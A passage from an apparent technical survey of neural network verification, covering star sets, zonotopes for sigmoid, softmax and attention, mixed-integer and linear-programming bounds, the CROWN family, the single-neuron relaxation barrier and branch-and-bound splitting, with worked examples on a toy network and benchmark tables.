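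In exact arithmetic, Scepter would compute the same bounds as the general method, so these gains are in speed, not tightness. Its analysis of VGG-16 finishes, but the bounds may be too loose to prove anything about the network. The speed can still lead to more proofs when a verifier splits the input box and has to analyse many parts. With a limit of 25 seconds per instance, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues proved 68 properties using Scepter on which the same splitting procedure timed out with auto_LiRPA.

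### Star sets

A star set consists of all points c + Vα for which the variables in α satisfy the linear constraints Cα ≤ d. A zonotope is the special case in which the only constraints are that each variable lies between −1 and 1.

Weighted sums are exact for stars too. Stars differ at the ReLU, where adding one constraint restricts a star to the part with z ≥ 0. The verifier can therefore cut the star along z = 0, leave z unchanged where it is positive, and set it to zero where it is negative. This gives two stars and introduces no error. In the small network, cutting along z₁ = 0 and then z₂ = 0 gives four stars, one for each on/off pattern of the two ReLUs. Together, their outputs cover exactly [0, 2], which proves A and C and refutes B.

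NNV's exact analysis works this way, so the number of pieces can double with every unstable neuron. Finding the range of an output also takes more work than with a zonotope, because the verifier must solve a linear program over the constraints instead of adding up coefficients. To avoid the doubling, a tool can keep a single star and add a new variable r for the ReLU output, with r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These three constraints form the same triangle as in a constrained zonotope and give [0, 3] for the small network.

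| Domain | Range of y | Property A (y ≤ 2.5) | Property C (y ≥ −0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | undecided | proved |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | undecided | undecided |
| DeepPoly, lower slope 0 | [0, 3] | undecided | proved |
| DeepPoly, lower slope 1 | [−2, 3] | undecided | undecided |
| Single star with triangles | [0, 3] | undecided | proved |
| Exact stars | [0, 2] | proved | proved |

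Tools based on stars usually combine several of these options. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first tries a deliberately loose approximation, then a tighter one that uses zonotopes to reduce computation, and finally the exact method where feasible. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, also uses several levels of abstraction while remaining complete. Both tools handle convolutional networks with ImageStars, a version of the star set for images introduced by Tran, Bak and colleagues.

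The linear programs are poorly suited to GPUs. Li and colleagues point out that the solvers typically run on CPUs, so a verifier that does everything else on a GPU has to wait for them. NNV runs all its star computations on CPUs, and nnenum's developers chose a competition machine without a GPU.

### Where the precision goes

All the approximate domains except intervals give an upper bound of 3. Along the edge where x₁ = 1, z₁ and z₂ always add up to 2 and neither is negative, so y is exactly 2. But these domains bound each ReLU separately, and the two upper lines add up to 3 everywhere on this edge (at z₁ = z₂ = 1, for example, each allows an output of 1.5). Changing the lower slope cannot help, because the error comes from the upper lines. To get a tighter bound, a verifier would need to bound both ReLUs jointly or split the instance.

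The error at a neuron depends on both the position and the width of its input interval. Li and colleagues compare a neuron with input range [−2, 18] to one with range [−4, 4]. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is 1.8 for the first neuron and 2.0 for the second, even though the first range is two and a half times as wide. The first neuron is active for most of its range, so its ReLU is closer to a straight line.

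These errors compound with depth, so bounds that are nearly exact after two layers can be useless after twenty. A ReLU with input range [−u, u] adds a zonotope error term of size u/4, so doubling the range doubles the error. The extra width passes into the next layer, where it makes some stable neurons unstable and increases the error of those already unstable.

### Properties about several inputs or networks

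Some properties concern more than one run of a network. Monotonicity, for example, relates the outputs for two inputs, and checking that a compressed network still behaves like the original requires comparing the two networks on the same input. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format can express such properties, which version 1.0 could not. PyRAT's developers say the tool can handle them because its *relational* zonotopes keep the relations between the various inputs and networks.

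Shared error terms make this possible, just as they let CORA turn a constraint on the outputs into one on the inputs. Take an input x from the small network's square and a second input x′ that differs from it by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. If a verifier bounds the two runs separately with intervals, z₁ lies in [−2, 2] and z₁′ in [−2.2, 2.2], which shows only that they differ by at most 4.2. If it instead uses a zonotope, with x′ expressed as x plus a small difference, the terms shared by the two runs cancel and the bound is the correct 0.2.

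Most of this advantage disappears at the ReLUs. Each run gets its own new error term, and these terms do not cancel, so the computed range for the difference between the two ReLU outputs grows to [−1.1, 1.2]. The true difference is still at most 0.2, because a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. A *differential* zonotope avoids this problem by tracking the difference between the runs separately, with its own rule at the ReLU. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies this method to global robustness, which concerns pairs of nearby inputs anywhere in the input space.

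### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

The zonotope rule for ReLU extends to curved functions. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses CORA on language models, describes a method that works for any function that acts on each neuron separately. The method approximates the function with a straight line and bounds the error with an interval.

Take the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. One sound choice for the slope λ is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. The curve is then at least as steep as the line everywhere between l and u, so σ(z) − λz never decreases, and its smallest and largest values lie at the two ends. For z between −2 and 2, this gives

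σ(z) = 0.105z + 0.5 + 0.171e.

The right-hand side ranges from 0.119 to 0.881, which is exactly the range of the sigmoid on this interval. Unlike the ReLU rule, this one never gives a neuron a wider range than intervals would. Halving the interval from [1, 2] to [1, 1.5] reduces the error from 0.022 to 0.006, almost a factor of four, whereas halving an interval at a ReLU's kink only halves the error.

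Softmax is harder because it mixes neurons. It turns a list of scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1, and the attention layers of a transformer use it to decide how much each word or image patch contributes. The weight of score i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which one can rewrite as

wᵢ = 1 / (exp(s₁ − sᵢ) + exp(s₂ − sᵢ) + …).

The rewritten form contains only differences of scores, so any shared error cancels. Suppose s₁ = 1 + e and s₂ = e, with e in [−1, 1]. Then s₁ − s₂ is always 1, so w₁ is 0.731. A zonotope gives exactly these values. Intervals only bound the difference between −1 and 3, which bounds w₁ between 0.27 and 0.95.

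Attention then multiplies these uncertain weights by other uncertain quantities, and a product of two error terms is no longer linear. For example,

(1 + 0.1e₁)(2 + 0.1e₂) = 2 + 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.01e₁e₂.

An ordinary zonotope has to replace the product e₁e₂ with a new, unrelated error term. One such replacement is harmless, but attention forms many such products, and their errors add up. Constrained polynomial zonotopes keep the product and also allow constraints between the terms. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies them to transformers. Its synthetic experiments include a two-layer model with 1,218 parameters, less than a tenth as many as an ACAS Xu network.

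Nobody seems to know how good these bounds are in general. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) classifies interval bounds for attention as first-order, meaning that halving the width of the input box only about halves the error. It reports that no one has established such a rate for zonotopes or linear bounds on transformers.

Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, argue that ordinary zonotopes are not expressive enough to handle softmax precisely. They use hybrid constrained zonotopes, which add linear constraints and variables that can only be −1 or 1. Such a variable can switch between two pieces, so the set no longer has to be convex, and it could follow both branches of a ReLU exactly. But finding the range of a neuron then becomes a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time to solve. Winninger and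 colleagues therefore use Lagrangian duality, a standard optimisation technique. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* had already combined zonotopes with Lagrangian methods by putting the zonotopes inside the optimisation. This recovered some of the dependence between neurons, which earlier Lagrangian verifiers had treated independently.

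## Bounding the outputs by optimisation

Optimisation-based verifiers maximise the amount by which the network's output violates the property. For property A (y ≤ 2.5), the violation is y − 2.5, the negative of the margin from the PGD search. If its maximum over X is zero or less, no allowed input breaks the property, so the answer is unsat. If the maximum is positive, the input that attains it is a counterexample. For local robustness, the violation is yⱼ − yₜ, the score of a rival class j minus the score of the true class t, and the verifier solves one maximisation problem per rival.

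Let a₁ and a₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs in the small network. The task is to maximise y = a₁ + a₂. Only the equations a = ReLU(z) are nonlinear, and the methods below differ mainly in how they treat them.

### Mixed-integer programs

A linear program maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. A mixed-integer program also allows variables that must be whole numbers. One extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, is enough to describe an unstable ReLU exactly. If z lies between l and u, the constraints are

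a ≥ 0
a ≥ z
a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)
a ≤ uδ.

When δ = 1, the second and third constraints force a = z. When δ = 0, the first and last constraints force a = 0. Stable neurons need no δ because they are already linear.

In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the last two constraints become a ≤ z + 2(1 − δ) and a ≤ 2δ. A solver finds that the maximum of a₁ + a₂ is 2. This proves property A, and it also refutes property B (y ≤ 1.9), because the solver returns an input that attains the maximum, such as (1, 0).

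A typical solver first lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program with the answer 3. It then tries δ₁ = 0 and δ₁ = 1 separately and gets 2 and 3. The second answer is still too loose, so the solver also fixes δ₂ in that case and gets 2 for both values. This takes five linear programs for two neurons, and in the worst case the number doubles with every additional unstable neuron.

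*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) applied this encoding to image classifiers with up to 107,496 ReLUs. Much of the verifier's speed came from tight bounds l and u. Any valid bounds make the encoding exact, but loose ones weaken the linear programs that the solver relies on. Some earlier verifiers used a single constant M in place of both −l and u. For the neuron with range [−2, 18] from the previous section, M would be 18, and the linear program would allow a to reach 9 at z = 0, whereas the separate bounds allow only 1.8.

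On one classifier for the MNIST handwritten digits, switching to a single constant raised the mean time per image from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds. Most of the increase came from computing bounds for the hidden neurons, but the final search also slowed from 0.08 seconds to 133 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues compute interval bounds first and solve linear programs only for neurons that these bounds leave unstable. Without this shortcut, the mean time roughly doubled.

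The number of unstable neurons predicts the solving time better than the size of the network does. These are their averages per image on MNIST at ε = 0.1:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional, trained to be easy to certify | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, trained on PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained to be easy to certify | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
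| One hidden layer, trained with a semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The smallest network took the longest. Unstable neurons are only part of the explanation. The bounds also failed to rule out any rival classes on that network, while they ruled out between three and seven on the others.

Exact answers also show how much an attack misses. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.4, the error under attack was 39.2% when estimated with PGD and 49.0% when computed exactly. For a version of the network trained and tested at ε = 0.1, the figures were 4.1% and 4.4%.

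According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, after tightening the bounds on the hidden neurons by other means.

### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues tested on ACAS Xu, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats z and a as separate variables, whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU constraint until the algorithm repairs them (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when it has to.

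A search for a counterexample to property B could run like this:

1. Start with every variable at zero. The output is too low, so raise a₁ to 2, which gives y = 2. The linear constraints now hold, but z₁ is still 0, and ReLU(0) is not 2.
2. Repair this by raising z₁ to 2. Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂, both inputs must be 1, which makes z₂ = 0.
3. The second ReLU already has a₂ = 0, so everything agrees. The input (1, 1) is a counterexample.

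No splitting was necessary. For property A, a counterexample needs y above 2.5, so the solver might try a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.6. Repairing the first ReLU again leads to the input (1, 1) and z₂ = 0, which does not match a₂ = 0.6. Lowering a₂ to 0 makes y too small, and raising z₂ to 0.6 would require x₁ = 1.3. Other repairs fail too, because no counterexample exists. The solver has to split, and the linear constraints in each case then contradict each other.

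Postponing the splits avoids many of them, but hard instances still require solving a long series of linear problems. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change to one input of a 300-neuron network. Tjeng and colleagues report that their mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at this task on MNIST, although they took the Reluplex times from another paper.

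Marabou, the exact solver that succeeded Reluplex, alternates between searching and tightening the bounds on the network's neurons. By default, it tightens them with the abstract domain DeepPoly.

### The triangle relaxation

The first linear program in the mixed-integer search allowed δ to be a fraction. A short calculation shows what this does to a single ReLU. The two upper constraints are

a ≤ z + 2 − 2δ
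a ≤ 2δ.

Adding them cancels δ and leaves 2a ≤ z + 2, or

a ≤ z/2 + 1.

Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this describes a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. Conversely, every point of the triangle satisfies the relaxed encoding, with δ = a/2. For general bounds, the same calculation gives a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is DeepPoly's upper line.

With both ReLUs replaced by their triangles, the upper bound is therefore the same as DeepPoly's, y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The linear program attains 3, for example at the input (1, 0) with a₁ = a₂ = 1.5, so property A remains unproved. The real network cannot produce this solution, because both ReLUs output 1 at this input. The input is still worth testing, and here it is a counterexample to property B.

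Linear programs avoid the doubling but can still be slow. The triangles need bounds on every hidden neuron, and finding the tightest ones means solving two linear programs per neuron.

### CROWN and the choice of slopes

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes bounds without a linear-programming solver. It replaces the two lower edges of each triangle with a single line αz and substitutes backwards from the output to the inputs, as DeepPoly does.

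The sign of each coefficient decides which line to substitute, which matters whenever a property compares two scores. To bound a₁ − a₂ from below, CROWN uses the lower line for a₁ and the upper line for a₂. With α₁ = 0, this gives

a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0 − (z₂/2 + 1) = −(x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 ≥ −2,

which is the true minimum. With α₁ = 1, the bound drops to −3.

CROWN picks each slope from the range of that neuron alone. *α-CROWN* instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. For property C (y ≥ −0.5), the lower bound is

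y ≥ α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ = (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂.

Its smallest value over the square is −(α₁ + α₂) − |α₁ − α₂|, which equals −2·max(α₁, α₂). Slopes of 1 therefore fail and slopes of 0 succeed, as they did with DeepPoly. Gradient ascent finds good slopes by lowering whichever is larger. Starting from slopes of 0.8 and 0.5, with a step that changes a slope by 0.4, it runs as follows:

| Round | α₁ | α₂ | Lower bound on y |
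| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The last bound is above −0.5, so property C holds. Like PGD, α-CROWN follows a gradient obtained from a backward pass, but it changes the slopes of the lines rather than the input. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN can stop after any round and keep the best bound so far.

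In deeper networks, the slopes also affect the bounds on later hidden neurons, and those bounds determine the upper lines. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN optimises the hidden-layer bounds together with the final one. SuperSimple's 544 proofs in 2026 are a rough measure of how much CROWN and α-CROWN can prove without splitting.

### Where the two families meet

Salman and colleagues report that DeepPoly and CROWN give numerically identical bounds, although DeepPoly came from abstract interpretation and CROWN from optimisation. They found the same for the zonotope method DeepZ and the optimisation-based method Fast-Lin. The single star with triangles from the previous section also gives the same bounds as the linear program above, because the two have the same constraints.

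| Lower side of an unstable ReLU | From abstraction | From optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one line, parallel to the upper line | DeepZ | Fast-Lin |
| one line with slope chosen per neuron | DeepPoly | CROWN |
| both edges of the triangle | single star | linear program |

The implementations still differ. DeepZ and DeepPoly, for example, account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

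Linear programming has a concept, *duality*, that explains why the results agree. Every linear program has a dual problem, which looks for a proof of a bound instead of a point that attains it. The proof assigns a non-negative weight to each constraint so that the weighted constraints add up to a bound on the objective. For y ≤ 3, it is enough to give weight 1 to each of

a₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1, a₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1 and x₁ ≤ 1.

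A proof of a lower bound on y must split a total weight of 1 between a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z at each ReLU. Weights of 1 − α and α, respectively, give a ≥ αz, which is CROWN's lower line, so choosing the slope α means choosing weights in the dual problem. Any α from 0 to 1 is *feasible*, meaning that it gives a valid bound, though perhaps not the best one. In abstract interpretation, the same line helps describe a set that contains every output.

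Salman and colleagues proved that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum. α-CROWN can therefore, in principle, match the linear program when both use the same hidden-layer bounds, if it finds the best slopes.

Tools based on star sets use optimisation more directly, since they solve linear programs to find a neuron's range. Among the 2026 entries, nnenum and n2v use standard solvers for this, GLPK and HiGHS respectively.

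A verifier can compute an abstract set once and check many properties against it, whereas α-CROWN fits the slopes of its lines to a particular property. For example, slopes of 0 are best for property C, but proving that y ≥ 2x₁ requires both slopes to be 1.

### The limit of single-neuron relaxations

For the small network, all the methods in the table above give an upper bound of 3. The hidden bounds [−2, 2] are already exact, so they cannot be tightened. No method can shrink the triangle either, because it is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU on that range.

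Salman and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input z, can do better than the linear program with triangle relaxations and the tightest hidden-layer bounds that such linear programs can provide. Even methods that start from the dual of the exact, unrelaxed problem have the same optimum. The later α-CROWN is also subject to the limit, because its lines never cut into the triangle.

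Salman and colleagues computed the limit to find out whether it matters in practice. They solved linear programs for the hidden neurons as well as the outputs, using 1,000 CPU nodes and more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with PGD, a fast dual method by Wong and Kolter, and mixed-integer programming with a one-hour timeout.

The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The PGD column gives the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unaltered or after an attack. The other columns give the share that each method failed to prove robust.

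| Training | ε | PGD | Mixed-integer | Best linear program | Fast dual method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.1% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To be easy to certify | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

On the network trained on PGD attacks, the best linear program proved about 10 percentage points more images robust than the fast method. The mixed-integer solver proved 27 points more than the linear program, which had therefore missed at least that many robust images.

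Salman and colleagues also compared the largest ε that each method could certify with the smallest ε at which PGD succeeded. On MNIST, the two differed by a factor of 1.5 to 5 for networks trained normally or on PGD attacks. The comparison used only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap could come from PGD missing closer adversarial inputs. But Tjeng and colleagues found a similar gap using exact distances. On small MNIST networks, the best certified distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial input.

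The limit matters much less for networks trained to be easy to certify, as the last row of the table shows and as Salman and colleagues acknowledge. If the aim is to produce a provably robust network rather than verify an existing one, training can make a loose relaxation accurate enough.

### Getting past the limit

Salman and colleagues' limit applies only to ReLU relaxations that use just the range of z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids the limit by also using the weighted sum that produces z, while still treating one neuron at a time.

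It is enough to prove property A. The first ReLU outputs either x₁ + x₂ or 0. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1, neither value exceeds 1 + x₂. By the same argument, the second ReLU never exceeds 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

The triangle for the first ReLU allows any value up to (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, the average of 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂. The tighter relaxation requires the output to be no greater than either. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such constraints, so an algorithm has to add them as needed. In experiments, the paper's fast propagation method proved more than the strongest possible method that uses only the triangle relaxation.

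*Multi-neuron relaxations* constrain several ReLUs together. For the small network, one might look for the smallest d that satisfies

(a₁ − z₁/2) + (a₂ − z₂/2) ≤ d.

The triangles give d = 2, with 1 from each neuron. Checking the on/off patterns gives a smaller value. The left side equals x₁ if both ReLUs are on, x₂ if only the first is on, −x₂ if only the second is on, and −x₁ if both are off. None of these exceeds 1, so d = 1 is valid. Since z₁/2 + z₂/2 = x₁, the new constraint is a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, which again gives y ≤ 2.

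Finding such constraints for a whole network takes a lot of computation, because a group of k ReLUs has 2ᵏ on/off patterns and many possible combinations of coefficients. With coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, a group of two neurons has 4 combinations that involve more than one neuron, a group of three has 20 and a group of four has 72. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) therefore computes the constraints for only two or three neurons at a time, chosen with a score adapted from methods that decide which neuron to split. Much as in the calculation above, the procedure then fixes the coefficients, bounds d for each on/off pattern and keeps the weakest bound.

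Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks, with a time limit of 235 minutes per question. Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly bounds alone and 301 with the partial multi-neuron constraints. A version that computed constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, mostly because it ran out of time.

The improvement is uneven. Of the 99 extra answers, 65 came from a single network with eight hidden layers. Plain Marabou was faster on many easy questions because it did not need the additional constraints. The version for nearly all neurons did best on one of the six networks, solving all 36 questions while the partial version solved 29. For four networks, every question concerned the same image. Shmuel and Katz did not compare their method with α,β-CROWN or with established multi-neuron methods such as PRIMA, so the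 experiment shows that the method improves Marabou but not that it outperforms the best available tools.

*Semidefinite relaxations* also account for interactions between neurons, by constraining products of their values. Salman and colleagues note that these relaxations can be tighter or looser than the triangle relaxation, depending on the network. Tjeng and colleagues report that a semidefinite verifier proved robustness for 372 images on which their exact mixed-integer solver reached its time limit.

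The joint constraint a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is an example of a *cutting plane*. It holds for every real run of the network but removes some of the impossible points that a relaxation allows. Mixed-integer solvers add cutting planes routinely. Linear bound propagation can use them too, by giving each one a weight in the dual proof. If the joint constraint gets weight w and the two triangle constraints get weight 1 − w, then

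y ≤ w(x₁ + 1) + (1 − w)(x₁ + 2) = x₁ + 2 − w ≤ 3 − w.

Any w from ½ to 1 therefore proves property A, and gradient ascent can adjust w along with the slopes. α,β-CROWN includes two methods of this kind. GCP-CROWN takes its cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS learns them while splitting an instance.

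## Splitting an undecided instance until every part is settled

The triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3 for the small network, which leaves property A (y ≤ 2.5) undecided. *Branch and bound* divides such a problem into parts and bounds each part separately. The bounds on a part are usually tighter, because fewer neurons are unstable there or their ranges are narrower. The procedure is as follows:

1. Put the whole instance on a list of open parts.
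2. Take a part off the list and compute an upper bound on the violation (y − 2.5 for property A). If it is zero or less, the part contains no counterexample, so go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on an input from the part, such as the one where the relaxed violation is largest. If it is a counterexample, stop and answer sat.
4. If it is not, split the part into two parts that together cover it, and add both to the list.
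5. If the list is empty, answer unsat. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The unsat answer is sound because the parts cover every allowed input. The verifier can bound each part independently, so a GPU can process many at once. If time runs out, the worst bound among the remaining parts still holds for the whole instance.

Splitting can make a very large difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, tested an MNIST classifier trained to withstand attacks, with ε = 0.3. Plain CROWN bounds proved 1.0% of 200 test images robust. A verifier that also split the problem proved 70.5%, taking 21 seconds per image on average. A PGD attack had already ruled out anything above 76.5%. (The comparison slightly flatters splitting, because the second verifier also optimised the slopes of its lower lines, as α-CROWN does.)

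### Property A, split two ways

A *neuron split* divides a part according to whether one unstable ReLU is on or off. In each half that ReLU is linear, so it no longer needs a relaxation. For property A, the verifier gets the same tree as the mixed-integer solver did:

| Part | y is at most | Largest value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| whole square | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split neuron 1 |
| neuron 1 off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
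| neuron 1 on | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | split neuron 2 |
| neuron 1 on, neuron 2 on | 2x₁ | 2 | closed |
| neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | closed |

An *input split* cuts the range of one input instead. The ReLUs may stay unstable, but their ranges shrink and the triangles shrink with them. Splitting x₁ gives:

| Range of x₁ | y is at most | Largest value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
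| [−1, 1] | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split |
| [−1, 0] | (2x₁ + 4)/3 | 1.33 | closed |
| [0, 1] | (4x₁ + 4)/3 | 2.67 | split |
| [0, 0.5] | 1.2x₁ + 1.2 | 1.8 | closed |
| [0.5, 1] | 1.6x₁ + 0.8 | 2.4 | closed |

Both methods prove property A with five bounds, but only neuron splitting can prove y ≤ 2, which is also true. The neuron splits above already prove it, since every closed part has a bound of exactly 2. With input splits, the part next to the edge x₁ = 1 always remains open. If that part has width w, its bound is 2 + 2w/(2 + w), which gets closer to 2 with every split but never reaches it. Splitting x₂ as well does not help, because neuron 1 stays unstable in any part around the corner (1, −1).

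Neuron splitting can give a complete verifier for ReLU networks because a network has finitely many ReLUs to split. Input splitting with these bounds can run forever on a property that holds with zero margin.

### Few inputs or many

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving every input range once gives 32 parts, and halving them all again gives 1,024, which is still manageable. Each split also narrows the ranges of many hidden neurons. In the small network, restricting x₁ to [0, 1] shrinks both ReLU ranges from [−2, 2] to [−1, 2].

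For a 32-by-32 colour image, halving each of the 3,072 ranges once would give 2³⁰⁷² parts, a number with 925 digits. Halving only a few achieves little. If a neuron sums all the pixel values with equal weights, halving one pixel's range narrows the neuron's range by less than 0.02%. Splitting a neuron removes all of that neuron's relaxation error, however many pixels feed into it.

The small changes allowed in image benchmarks also leave many neurons stable, so there are fewer to split. The input boxes for ACAS Xu can cover a large part of the possible encounters, which may leave more ReLUs unstable. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) excludes ACAS Xu and another benchmark, nn4sys, from its tests of neuron splitting because both have few inputs and therefore need input splits.

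### How a neuron split enters the bound

Fixing a ReLU as off sets its output to 0 and restricts the inputs to those with z ≤ 0. CROWN can use the zero output but not the restriction on inputs, because it ends by maximising a linear expression over the whole input box.

The tree for property A did not need the second fact, so here is a separate sum. Suppose a verifier is working on the part where neuron 1 is off, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and has to bound

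1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.

The maximum over the box is 3, at (1, 1). But that input is not in the part, because x₁ + x₂ is 2 there. *β-CROWN*, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds the term −β(x₁ + x₂), where β is any number that is at least zero. This term is never negative on the part, so the new expression is still a valid upper bound:

(1.5 − β)x₁ + (0.5 − β)x₂ + 1 ≤ |1.5 − β| + |0.5 − β| + 1.

| β | Bound |
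| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |

The best bound is 2, which is also the true maximum on the part, reached at (1, −1). With β = 0, the method reduces to CROWN. The verifier adjusts β and the slopes α together by gradient steps, and it can stop at any point because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound.

In a deeper network, z₁ is usually not a simple sum of the inputs. β-CROWN therefore adds its term when the backward substitution reaches the split neuron's layer, and the remaining substitutions carry it back to the inputs. Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best α and β, the result equals that of a linear program that includes the split constraints, provided both use the same hidden-layer bounds. β-CROWN can give a better result than the linear program if it tightens those bounds during the optimisation.

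The multipliers also make the method complete. Some combinations of neuron states are impossible, and a verifier that cannot recognise them may never close the corresponding parts. Suppose a third neuron has input x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and the verifier sets it on while neuron 1 is off. No input satisfies both constraints. With the same β on each, the added terms are

−β(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = −0.5β.

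If the constraints on a part contradict each other, raising β lowers the bound without limit, so the verifier can mark the part as settled. Plain CROWN would need a linear-programming solver to detect the contradiction.

### Choosing what to split

A bad choice of split can double the work at every level of the tree. If the verifier had split x₂ instead of x₁ for property A, both halves would have had a bound of 2.67. It would have needed to split each half again, ending with four closed parts and seven computed bounds instead of three parts and five bounds.

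Trying every possible split would take too long in a large network, so a common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. It can make this estimate using only the terms for the neuron being split, because the dual form of the bound is a sum with separate terms for each neuron. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses such estimates to shortlist splits, then computes the bounds for those splits and picks the best one.

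Li and colleagues argue that such rules waste information from the failed proof. When a bound is too loose, there is an input at which the relaxed network breaks the property. If the real network behaves correctly at this input, the counterexample is *spurious*, and the difference between the two networks shows where the relaxation is too loose. Their method, DRG-BaB, works like this for property A:

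1. The failed bound is y ≤ x₁ + 2. It is largest at x₁ = 1, for any x₂. The method's rule for such ties gives x₂ = −1.
2. The real output at (1, −1) is 2, so the counterexample is spurious.
3. At this input, z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2. The upper line for neuron 1 gives 1 where the ReLU gives 0, while the upper line for neuron 2 gives the correct value, 2.
4. All of the error comes from neuron 1, so the method splits that neuron.

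In general, the score is this error multiplied by the neuron's weight in the final bound. DRG-BaB counts only errors from upper lines, because α-CROWN can already adjust the lower lines. Finding the input takes almost no extra computation, because a linear expression over a box reaches its maximum at a corner determined by the signs of its coefficients.

Li and colleagues added the method to α,β-CROWN and counted the average number of splits ("branches") on robustness questions:

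| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 |

DRG-BaB did much better than BaBSR on the Deep network, but worse on Wide and slightly worse on MNIST. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the lowest mean time on three. DRG-BaB had a lower median time than FSB on all four, so it seems to be quicker on typical questions but to do badly on a few hard ones. Measuring the errors at the spurious counterexample helps, at least on the Wide network, where measuring them at the centre of the input box instead raised the average number of branches from 52,884 to 79,847.

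A verifier can also save time by skipping levels of the tree. Ren and colleagues' method, BMiner, predicts how many splits a part will need from how fast its bound is improving. If the lower bound on the margin is −6 for the whole problem and −4 after two splits, the bound should reach zero after about six splits in total. BMiner fixes all six neurons at once, without computing the bounds in between, and corrects the prediction if it was too high or too low. It then returns to the cases it skipped, in which one or more of the six neurons are in the other state.

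Compared with α,β-CROWN, this reduced the mean time by 17% to 29% across five networks, although it was up to 17% slower on individual problems. It raised the number of properties proved only from 364 to 373 out of 500. The prediction relies on the bounds improving along a path, which they nearly always do. Ren and colleagues found that in α,β-CROWN, between 0.1% and 3.4% of the steps from a part to one of its halves made the bound worse. This can happen because the verifier searches for new slopes in each part and may find worse ones.

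### When the worst bound hardly moves

Bounds can improve at every step but still improve too slowly. Suppose a network adds the outputs of ten copies of the small network, each with its own two inputs. Its largest output is 20, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 30. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20.5.

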